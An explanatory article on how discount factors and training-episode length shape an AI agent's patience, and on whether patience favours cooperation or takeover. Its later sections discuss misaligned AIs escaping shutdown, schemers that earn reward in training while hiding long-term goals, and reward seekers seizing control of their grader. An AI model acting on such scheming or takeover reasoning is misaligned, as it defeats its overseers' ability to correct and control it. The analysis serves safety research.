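# Patience in AI agents: how training sets it, and whether it favours cooperation or takeover

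## Discount rates, horizons and the choice between cooperation and takeover

Patience is the weight that an agent gives to later outcomes relative to earlier ones. A patient agent will accept a loss this year for a larger gain in ten years. Economists have studied patience in people since the nineteenth century, mostly to explain why some save and others spend. The question now extends to artificial intelligence because companies are building AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, and training may make these agents more or less patient, by design or by accident.

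Much of the interest comes from concern about misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Such an AI could keep working with people and benefit from that, or it could attempt a takeover, seizing lasting control against the will of its human overseers. Patience can favour either choice, because an AI that cares about the distant future has more to gain both from a long relationship with humans and from permanent control.

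### Discount factors and horizons

The usual way to quantify patience goes back to a 1937 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that earlier writers had explained choices over time by a mixture of psychological motives, and that Samuelson's model compressed these into a single parameter. He did not claim that people behave this way, but economists adopted the model, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

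In this model the agent multiplies the value of an outcome by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay, so a reward r that arrives after t periods is worth δᵗr today. The discount rate ρ expresses the same discounting as an interest rate, with δ = 1/(1+ρ). A discount factor of 0.9 per year therefore corresponds to a discount rate of about 11 percent a year.

The discount factor is easier to picture as an effective horizon or a half-life. The effective horizon is a rough measure of how many periods ahead the agent looks. It is the sum of the weights on all periods, 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which equals 1/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9 and yearly periods, the horizon is 10 years, and the agent values one unit of benefit every year for ever, starting now, as much as ten units today. Periods beyond the horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight. The half-life is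 the delay at which an outcome loses half its value, or ln(0.5)/ln(δ).

| δ per year | Effective horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 69 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000 years | 693 years |

Small differences in the discount factor δ matter a great deal when it is near 1. With an annual δ of 0.99, an outcome a century away keeps 37 percent of its value, compared with about 0.003 percent at 0.9. The length of the period matters just as much. A discount factor of 0.99 is patient when applied yearly, but an agent that applies it daily gives an outcome one year away less than 3 percent of its full weight.

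### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every period of delay. The main alternative as a description of behaviour is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r after a delay t has the value V = r/(1+kt), where a larger k means less patience. With hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over the first few periods and then increasingly slowly.

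Only the hyperbolic formula can make an agent reverse its preference just because time has passed. Frederick and colleagues give the standard example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If k = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about $92, so the agent takes the $100 today. When both rewards are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/7, or $14.29, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or $15.28, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. The larger reward is 10 percent bigger in both cases, but the extra day raises the divisor by 20 percent in the near case and by less than 3 percent in the far one.

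An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 per day prefers $99 today to $100 tomorrow, and $99 in 30 days to $100 in 31 days, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same 10%. It therefore keeps to its plans as the date approaches, provided that its discount factor stays the same. A hyperbolic discounter can plan to wait for the larger reward and then take the smaller one when it is about to become available, which makes it an unreliable partner in any long-term agreement.

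People's discounting looks more hyperbolic than exponential. When Richard Thaler asked subjects in 1981 how much money they would need later in place of $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. But Frederick and colleagues found that estimated rates no longer fell with longer horizons once they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. They also report work by Daniel Read suggesting that people discount a stretch of time more heavily when an experimenter divides it into shorter intervals, which would produce some of the same data even if people didn't discount hyperbolically.

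### Patience, survival, foresight and task length

An agent may neglect the future for reasons unrelated to how much it cares about it. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish "time discounting", which covers any reason for giving a later outcome less weight, from "time preference", which is the preference for having a benefit sooner simply because it is sooner. The distinction matters in practice for AI because each reason for discounting is affected by different things.

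One reason to discount future rewards is that the agent may not be around to receive them. John Rae, who began the economic study of discounting in 1834, remarked that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals" and attributed this to the danger of their work. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on work by the biologist Peter Sozou to set out how this risk is mathematically equivalent to time preference. If an agent faces a known, constant risk of dropping out each period, it should weight a reward t periods away by its chance of lasting that long. That chance shrinks by a constant factor each period, just as δᵗ does.

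An agent may not know how large the risk is. If its beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that it thinks small risks more likely than large ones, its chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1+kt), the hyperbolic formula. Each period it survives is evidence that the danger was low to begin with, so later periods look safer than earlier ones. An agent that reverses its preference as a reward gets closer therefore need not be making a mistake. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now, for fear that he will not return, but would wait for the larger sum if the choice were between day 365 and day 366.

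An agent may also discount later outcomes both because it prefers earlier ones and because it may not survive to see them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that humans may shut down at any step, and multiplies its discount factor by its chance of surviving the step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown, the product is 0.9801, and the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 50. To an outside observer, this AI would look half as patient as it is. An agent's effective discount rate is the rate at which it devalues later outcomes, as inferred from its choices, whatever the cause.

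The cause of discounting still matters, because the agent can sometimes do something about it. Time preference applies equally to every option, but the risk of shutdown applies only to options that leave humans able to shut the AI down. An AI that escaped human control would therefore escape that part of its discounting. How much the risk of shutdown adds to discounting also depends on what the agent wants. Growiec and Prettner (2025), writing about people, find that the risk of human extinction always adds to the discount rate, whereas people can hedge against their own deaths, partly or fully, by having children. An AI might be in a similar position if a copy or successor would keep pursuing its goals after a shutdown. It would then have less reason to discount the future because of shutdown risk than an AI that cared only about its own operation.

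Foresight is separate from patience, since an agent can care about the next decade and still be bad at predicting what will happen in it. Economists noticed this in people long ago; Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, show how easily an experimenter could mistake poor planning for patience. They offered language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and in some versions the money had to arrive within a few years. Choosing the ten-year option under such a deadline shows poor planning rather than patience, because the money would arrive too late.

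The remaining source of confusion is the term "time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses for a widely quoted measure of how long a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

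A model's task-completion time horizon does not measure how much it cares about the future. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can act on its own; agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The figure also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software, but this gap is not evidence that models are less patient when they use a screen. A model could complete a month-long engineering project and give no weight to anything after the project ends. Training on longer tasks might also make a model more patient, but that claim needs separate evidence.

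### The choice that a misaligned AI faces

Of the training methods that shape an AI agent's dispositions, reinforcement learning bears most directly on patience. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that comes close to maximising long-term reward in an environment the agent does not fully know. The method is now central to training language models, which earn reward for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Experience usually comes in episodes that have an end, such as one game or one coding task. The training objective often includes a discount factor, γ, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent short-sighted when γ is close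 to 0. But γ describes what training rewards, and the trained agent's own discount factor, δ, may be different.

Suppose training has produced a misaligned AI with some δ, and that it chooses between actions by comparing what each would bring it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out what would have to be true for such an AI to rationally attempt a takeover. The AI would need to be able to make a plan and stick to it, and it would also need to care about outcomes far enough ahead. An AI that wants only to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if it can't do so in that time. Its horizon has to be long enough for the plan to work and for the AI to use the power afterwards. Even then, it would have to prefer attempting a takeover to the best alternative that involves no such attempt.

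Cooperation brings an AI benefits over time. People might give a cooperative AI computing power, resources or freedom to pursue some of its own projects, for as long as they keep it running and honour their agreement with it. But the drawbacks and dangers of takeover come early, and most of its benefits come late, after the AI has control and no one can take it away.

A takeover attempt may also fail. Saklakov assumes for simplicity that any AI which confronts humans wins and suffers only a one-off loss, but Carlsmith makes the chance of failure central. He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the premise that takeover would be very easy. If success is far from certain, the AI has to weigh how bad failure would be and how much better success is than the peaceful alternative. Its attitude to risk then matters as well as its patience. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points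 out that if extra resources are worth less and less to an AI, a fairly modest but certain offer can be better for it than a gamble on having everything. An AI with a strong enough aversion to the means of takeover, such as deceiving or killing people, might refuse to attempt it whatever its discount factor.

Making an AI impatient can discourage slow deception, but it can also weaken the AI's reasons to cooperate. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise, proposes giving a question-answering AI a utility function that drops to zero after a set date. The AI would then have no use for deceptive schemes that would benefit it only after that date. This argument is sound, but the cut-off also removes the value of everything humans could offer later, including rewards for good behaviour up to that point. If the AI could gain from a quick theft or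 lie before the deadline, it would have no future dealings to protect by holding back.

Patience raises the value of both cooperation and a successful takeover, because a working relationship and lasting control each bring benefits year after year, and a patient AI gives more weight to the later years. A higher δ alone therefore does not determine which the AI will prefer. Patience also makes a failed takeover worse for the AI, because it would probably forfeit the later benefits of cooperation, which it values more the more patient it is. This is a weaker deterrent if the AI expects few such benefits, for example because it expects humans to shut it down next month, however patient it is.

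## How reinforcement learning weights earlier and later reward

Reinforcement learning gives each reward a weight that depends on when it arrives. The training algorithm adds up the weighted rewards to get a single number, the return, and favours actions that lead to a high one. The standard form is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ is the training discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can collect either 1 point now or 10 points later. Ten points after 20 steps add 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.22, to the return, so training favours waiting. After 25 steps they add only about 0.72, so training favours taking the 1 point now.

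This is the same formula as in Samuelson's model, but t counts the agent's steps instead of years, and the developer picks γ. A step might be a move in a video game, a word of text or a call to a search engine.

### Why engineers discount

Some tasks never end, and without a discount their returns can be infinite. An algorithm then can't distinguish a policy that earns a point every minute from one that earns a point every hour. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds 1 point, the return can't exceed 1/(1−γ). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that discounting gives strong guarantees that standard methods for calculating returns will converge.

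Developers often discount in tasks that do end, because discounting reduces noise. The return that follows an early move in a long game includes the luck of every later move. Suppose each of 1,000 steps adds independent random variation with a variance of 1. The undiscounted return then has a variance of 1,000, but with γ = 0.99 the variance is about 50. The algorithm therefore needs far fewer games to learn whether the early move helped. But a real consequence of that move 300 steps later counts for only 5 percent of its value. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) starts from a problem with no discounting and introduces γ as a setting of the algorithm that lowers variance but adds bias.

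A lower γ can also help when data are scarce. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a standard way to avoid overfitting a small sample. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with a lower γ even when the real objective has no discount. But a lower γ can also make the agent miss later consequences that matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that larger discount factors eased problems with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

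Some developers set γ with a formula. *XQCfD* (2026) sets it to 1 − 5/T, where T is the number of steps in an episode, and keeps the result between 0.95 and 0.995. A 500-step episode gets γ = 0.99 and an effective horizon of 100 steps, a fifth of the episode. The formula is based on the episode's length, not on how much anyone cares about the last 400 steps. Researchers also tend to evaluate agents without using γ. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that, on a standard set of Atari games, they train agents with a discount and then report undiscounted reward per episode, which is a different objective. A low γ in a published training run is therefore weak evidence that its developers wanted a short-sighted agent.

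### The discount schedule of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run, which it said lengthened the half-life of reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. Both half-lives are correct. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the system acted on every fourth frame, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds. At γ = 0.998, a reward loses half its value over ln(0.5)/ln(0.998) = 346 steps, or 46 seconds. At γ = 0.9997, this takes 2,310 steps, or 5 minutes and 8 seconds. The effective horizon rose from 67 seconds to 7.4 minutes.

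These were long horizons for the time; OpenAI gave half-lives of 0.5 and 4.4 seconds for two well-known earlier papers. But a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, so even with γ at 0.9997, a reward for victory keeps only 0.25% of its value when discounted back to the opening move. The agent also earned reward for kills, resources and other signs of progress, which helped because they came much sooner. When OpenAI trained a simpler one-on-one version and based reward only on the result of the game, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level of skill.

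Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of the horizon. They took a skilled agent trained with an effective horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different values of γ. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The team's goal throughout was to beat professional players. Raising γ served that goal better once the agent was skilled enough to plan ahead, and did not mean the team had started to care more about the end of the game.

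OpenAI Five trained on fragments of play that lasted only 34 seconds, yet it learned about consequences that were minutes away. Part of the network, the value function, predicted how much reward was still to come, so an action that raised this prediction could earn credit straight away. This kind of prediction lets training credit actions for rewards beyond the fragment, but not beyond the end of the episode, because the objective includes no reward after that.

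### Language models and the episode boundary

Developers usually train language models without a discount. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, the whole response is the episode, and a single reward R comes at the end, for example for a correct answer. With a discount factor γ and n steps left before the reward, the return is γⁿR. Nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, so the return is R at every token, however long the response. OpenAI Five's discount factor of 0.9997 would work badly here, because the first token of a 30,000-token solution would get about 0.01 percent of the credit for a correct answer.

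Developers can do without a discount because a response always ends, so its return is finite. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) note that most proofs that policy gradient algorithms converge assume γ below 1, and they analyse the case where γ = 1.

A training discount factor of 1 amounts to perfect patience only within an episode. Reward on the last step counts in full, but nothing that happens afterwards counts. A coding agent, for example, might fix a bug properly or with a patch that will fail next month. If both versions pass today's tests, they earn the same reward. The horizon of the training objective is therefore the end of the episode, and training software enforces it explicitly. In *GEM*, a collection of training environments (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), the software flags the end of each episode so that predictions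 about the next one can't affect credit in the one that has just finished.

For an agent that uses tools, the episode is usually the whole task, with all its searches, commands and replies. Many developers train such agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successes score +1.73 and the failures −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt, from first to last, gets that attempt's score. Liu and colleagues point out that this treats a whole interaction as a single action, which fixes γ at 1 and gives the agent no incentive to finish quickly.

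### Token costs, length penalties and limits

Computing time costs money and users dislike waiting, so developers often add an incentive to hurry. One way is to bring back the discount by setting γ below 1. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. With smaller values of γ, the model used fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 needed by the optimal strategy of halving the remaining range each time. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a research agent that searches the web, with a similar incentive. In a successful attempt of T steps, step i earns the final reward multiplied by γ^(T−i), so early steps earn more in a short successful attempt than in a long one.

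In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) proved that when the discount is mild enough (γ close enough to 1), the best policy first maximises the chance of a correct answer and only then minimises the length of successful responses. They note that a small fixed penalty for each step is equivalent to a discount in this setting. In their experiments on mathematics problems, models trained this way gave much shorter responses and were as accurate as models trained without a discount.

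How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose one method solves 90 percent of problems in 1,000 tokens and another solves 80 percent in 500. At γ = 0.9999, the expected discounted reward is 0.81 for the longer method and 0.76 for the shorter one, so training favours the longer one. At γ = 0.9997, the figures are 0.67 and 0.69, so training favours the shorter one, even though it fails twice as often.

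Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, measured a loss of this kind in agents that carry out everyday tasks across simulated apps. They applied γ = 0.95 to each turn, which consists of one action by the agent and the response to it. The first of 10 turns then gets 63 percent of the credit for final success, and the first of 40 turns gets 14 percent. The largest of their three models completed 65 percent of tasks with this discount and 79 percent without it. The two smaller models also did worse with the discount, by about 3 and 10 percentage points. Ma and colleagues call this loss a "length tax" and found it mostly in medium and hard tasks, where discounting discouraged steps that the agent needed.

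Other developers keep γ at 1 and penalise length separately. Yang and colleagues describe methods that penalise responses for exceeding a target length. They also describe ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to a response over a fixed number of tokens and tightens that limit as training proceeds. A limit on the number of turns has a similar effect. These limits end the episode sooner, and any success that would have come later earns no reward.

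Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gentler penalty for a coding agent, C(x) = ((1+kx)^(1−q) − 1)/(k(1−q)), where x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to be brief on an easy request but a weaker one to cut short a long task already under way. Cursor found that the penalty taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

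These incentives discourage effort rather than delay. Cursor's penalty doesn't count elapsed time, so it penalizes a two-hour command no more than a two-second one if their outputs are equally long. An agent could learn from this to use few words and commands, yet have no preference between a benefit today and the same benefit next month.

### Training on longer tasks

If an agent's horizon ends where its training episode ends, then longer training tasks extend the horizon. One obstacle to longer tasks is the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. According to Moonshot AI, an agent that keeps every web page it opens can fill the window within ten rounds of searching. The company added a mechanism that keeps important information and discards the rest, which let a single attempt run to more than 50 rounds. On an average task, the finished agent takes 23 reasoning steps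 and visits more than 200 web addresses.

Cursor trains its model to manage its own memory. When an attempt gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from it. On hard tasks, which can take hundreds of tool calls, it does this several times. Training applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so it encourages summaries that led to success and discourages those that lost something important. A good summary takes effort now and helps only later in the task, so this directly trains a modest form of investment.

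OpenAI calls the same process compaction. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced OpenAI's first model trained to work across several context windows in this way, over millions of tokens. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI also reported that the model had worked on a single assignment for more than 24 hours in internal tests, but gave no details of the work. These tests were of the finished model, so they don't show that any training episode lasted a day.

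Carrying information forward is of little use if the agent ignores it. *AutoCompact* (2026) compares summaries from two versions of a coding agent on the same task, one trained only to imitate examples and one also trained with reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained version recorded an unresolved syntax error in its summary but proposed to finish without further action, and its code failed because of a syntax error. The other version proposed in its summary to check its work before submitting it, and its code passed. This is only one example, but a reward at the end of the task can correct this kind of mistake.

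Longer episodes also make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. *ToolVerse* (2026) notes that a single reward after hundreds of actions gives no meaningful estimate of how much any one of them helped. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, whether it was decisive or wasted. It also provides no training signal when every attempt at a task fails, because all the attempts then score the same.

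Ma and colleagues get more information from the tests for task completion by running them after every turn. In one example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others, and three tests check the result. An attempt that moves the first alarm but switches off only one of the others fails overall, but it still earns 0.167 for each test it passes, on the turn when it passes that test. An attempt that only reads the list of alarms earns nothing. With this method, the smallest model completed 71.5 percent of the app tasks, compared with 67.5 percent for the best method that rewarded only the final outcome. Adding the same partial credit to an attempt's total score did not reliably help, so the gain depended on giving the credit at the right turn.

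Partial credit of this kind gives the agent some reward earlier without making the objective favour early reward over late reward. Ma and colleagues use no discount, so a point counts the same on any turn. A complete success earns 1.5 in total and a failure always earns less than 0.5, so an agent can't do better by collecting early points and giving up. The early rewards help the algorithm learn which actions lead to success at the end of a long task.

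### From steps to calendar time

At γ = 0.9997, the effective horizon is always about 3,333 steps, but those steps can cover minutes or years.

| Length of one step | Effective horizon at γ = 0.9997 |
|---|---|
| 0.133 seconds (OpenAI Five) | 7.4 minutes |
| 1 second | 56 minutes |
| 1 minute | 2.3 days |
| 1 hour | 139 days |
| 1 day | 9.1 years |

An agent that acted once a second and used this γ would value a reward a day away at about five trillionths of its full worth, and a reward a week away at less than one part in 10⁷⁸. To match an annual discount factor of 0.99, it would need a γ of about 0.9999999997 per second. Its effective horizon would then be roughly three billion steps, compared with the 20,000 steps in a game of Dota 2.

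Literal copying would also tie the agent's patience to the speed of its hardware. If a company ran the same agent ten times faster, 3,333 steps would take a tenth of the time, and the agent would seem a tenth as patient to the people working with it.

Training with γ = 1 avoids this conversion but leaves a similar problem at the episode boundary. A task with 200 tool calls takes ten minutes if each call lasts three seconds, and more than eight days if each call starts an hour-long computation. In both cases, the objective includes all reward up to the last step and none after it. An agent might learn a horizon based on the number of steps, the hours that usually passed or the completion of the task, and these could lead to very different behaviour on a job that runs for months. It might also learn a goal with no such limit.

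## Whether a short training horizon produces a short-sighted agent

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's behaviour directly and its goals only as a side effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Either habit earned full reward in training, so training could not favour the one the developers intended.

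An agent trained in short episodes may learn a goal that has no time limit. Suppose an agent earns a point for every gold coin it collects in a ten-minute episode. It might learn to want coins within those ten minutes, or to want coins whenever they come. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls the second a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about outcomes after the episode ends. Only a beyond-episode goal gives the agent a use for control that lasts past the episode.

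Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action when its consequences can still affect how training updates the agent. Developers usually pick a more natural unit, such as one game of chess or one conversation, which he calls the "intuitive episode". The two often coincide, but a developer who assumes they do may misjudge the time horizon that training rewards. The incentivized episode can't outlast the training run, so six months of training can't directly reward concern for anything more than six months away.

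### Why training might produce a short-sighted agent

Developers train neural networks with gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter would affect the reward. Events after the incentivized episode don't affect the gradients, so training puts no direct pressure on an agent to care about those events.

Training also penalises an agent that gives up reward now for a gain after the episode. If the coin collector spends its ten minutes building a mine that will produce 1,000 coins next month, it scores zero, whereas it scores ten if it picks up the ten coins in front of it, and training reinforces whatever led it to pick them up. Carlsmith imagines an agent with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If the agent wants someone to solve the problem eventually, it might write an open letter urging mathematicians to work on it, but the letter earns no reward, so training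 makes such letters rarer. Training on month-long episodes rewards planning over a month, but it still penalises an agent that gives up reward this month for a gain next year.

Developers can strengthen this pressure by offering the agent a mine in some episodes and penalising it for building one. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that expose an unwanted goal. It works best before the agent has situational awareness, which is an understanding that it is an AI in training and of how its behaviour affects the way training changes it. An agent with this understanding and a long-term goal might refuse the mine because it expects training to change that goal if it accepts. It would then score as well as an agent that wants only today's coins, and would keep its long-term goal. Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it seeks reward in training as a way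 to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

How well training removes goals that reduce reward also depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how far behaviour can fall short of the maximum reward without being trained away. An agent that devotes 1 percent of its effort to the distant future might survive training with a lot of slack, but with very little slack it would probably lose out to a more focused agent.

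### Why goals might have no time limit

Training can penalise a beyond-episode goal only if the goal leads to behaviour that earns less reward. Most episodes contain no mine, and when the best way to get coins in the long run is also the best way to get them now, agents with and without a time limit on their goals act identically, so they earn the same reward and receive the same updates. Carlsmith suspects that the goal without a limit may be the default in such cases, because a limit is an extra detail that something has to add. An agent that learns to solve whatever problem it is given may still care about the answer after its five-minute episode ends.

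A goal can lack a time limit without being about the future. A model might aim to give honest answers and be indifferent to what happens afterwards. It would have no reason to seize power so that it could be honest for longer. The worry about seizing power applies to goals about the state of the world, such as how many coins exist or how much profit a company makes.

Carlsmith thinks that the mismatch between an agent's steps and calendar time also makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if its limit matches a particular span of calendar time. He also considers that an agent might start with a jumble of habits and impulses, later reflect on them, and conclude that it really wants coins for all time. Similarly, some people came to care about the next trillion years by thinking about ethics, although evolution has run for only a few billion years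 and can't have selected for that concern. Carlsmith puts little weight on the analogy, since many reflective people still choose short-term aims. He worries that AI safety researchers who care about the very long term may too readily expect an AI to reach the same conclusion.

Language models learn to predict human text before they undergo reinforcement learning, and this earlier training may also affect their patience. People write about saving for retirement, raising children and building institutions, and a model that predicts such writing well has to represent the motives behind it. Reinforcement learning on ten-minute tasks doesn't necessarily erase those motives. The forum post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* makes the related point that a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning might favour goals that extend beyond the episode, and that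 these could survive if the selection against them is weak. But people also write about impulse purchases and broken resolutions, so imitation could make a model impatient too.

Developers have commercial reasons to want AIs that care about the long term. A company that wants an AI to maximise profit over the next year can't wait a year for the result of each training episode, but it can reward the AI today for decisions that an evaluator expects to be profitable over that year. Safety training already works somewhat like this. AI companies want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, and they teach this in conversations that last minutes.

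Rewarding an AI based on an evaluator's predictions of a plan's results might teach it to care about next year's profit, or only about the evaluator's opinion. Carlsmith also notes that an evaluator who predicts that a plan will make the company successful in three years may not be able to tell whether it will seriously harm others. Someone who waited three years could see the harm and penalise it. Rewarding predictions therefore makes it harder to control which long-term goal an AI learns.

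Carlsmith also thinks, more tentatively, that long episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely. An agent with month-long tasks gets more practice at predicting distant consequences and more opportunities to think about them. He admits he can't fully justify his intuition that such an agent would more easily come to care about the indefinite future.

A more worrying possibility is that training lengthens an agent's horizon because a schemer would earn more reward. Suppose an agent's curiosity sometimes distracts it from its task. If it wanted to satisfy that curiosity over centuries, it might work hard on every task now to keep its goal intact. But gradient descent works through tiny changes, and a slightly longer horizon may bring no benefit if the agent still couldn't escape human control within it. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the synapses of a man who mostly wants to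 spend time with his family, to make him care about the far future. He doesn't rule the possibility out, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve in a system with so many parameters are unreliable.

### Incentives that leak across episodes

The argument so far assumes that developers know where the incentivized episode ends. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that developers can easily get this wrong, even for an agent trained with a discount factor of zero. The paper used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent played against its past self, so its reward depended on its present and previous actions.

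| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. An agent should therefore cooperate if its discount factor (γ) is above 0.5 and defect if it is 0. Agents trained with a standard policy gradient algorithm and γ = 0 learned to defect, as predicted.

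The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best-performing fifth. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 0 on each step, while one that keeps defecting gets −0.5. Cooperators therefore scored higher when agents were compared, and the method copied them. Each agent still learned from its immediate reward alone, but the selection among agents favoured giving up immediate reward for more reward later. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons strengthened the effect.

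Cooperation also appeared without any selection among agents. Q-learning agents, which keep a running estimate of the value of each action, cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0 and no population. This happened because each agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation earn 0 and defection earn −0.5. It rarely saw the results of both actions after the same previous move, and its estimates for them stayed close together.

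Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near the level without population-based training, although it still reached 20 percent in some small populations. The method didn't work in a simulation of a news site, where a system's task was only to predict which articles users would click. With population-based training, the system became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. It could improve its score by making its audience easier to predict.

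These agents were tiny; in the prisoner's dilemma, a single number determined how often the policy gradient agent defected. The experiments show that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they are little guide to how large the effect would be in a language model. Carlsmith expects the pressure from gradients to be much stronger in general than selection among whole agents or training methods, including the informal selection when researchers try several methods and keep the one that works best.

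### Which kind of reward seeker to expect

That informal selection matters more if an AI might behave well to pass it. Much of the recent debate concerns reward seekers, AIs that pursue whatever their grader (the person or program that scores them) rewards. An on-episode reward seeker wants a high score only on the present episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also wants high scores in future, so it could gain from taking permanent control of the scoring. Carlsmith warns against assuming that an AI that wants the reward it gets in training must want reward for all time.

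*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* concludes that on-episode reward seekers are the most likely result, because reinforcement learning favours them, particularly in training that involves several agents or continues during use. But it says that a beyond-episode reward seeker that behaves well to protect its goal is also moderately likely, and predicts that repeated rounds of development will favour such an AI. For example, developers might keep changing their methods until a model stops misbehaving, and mistake a model that hides its goal for a success. These conclusions rest on a judgement about competing pressures, and no experiment has yet measured the relative strength of those pressures in a leading model.

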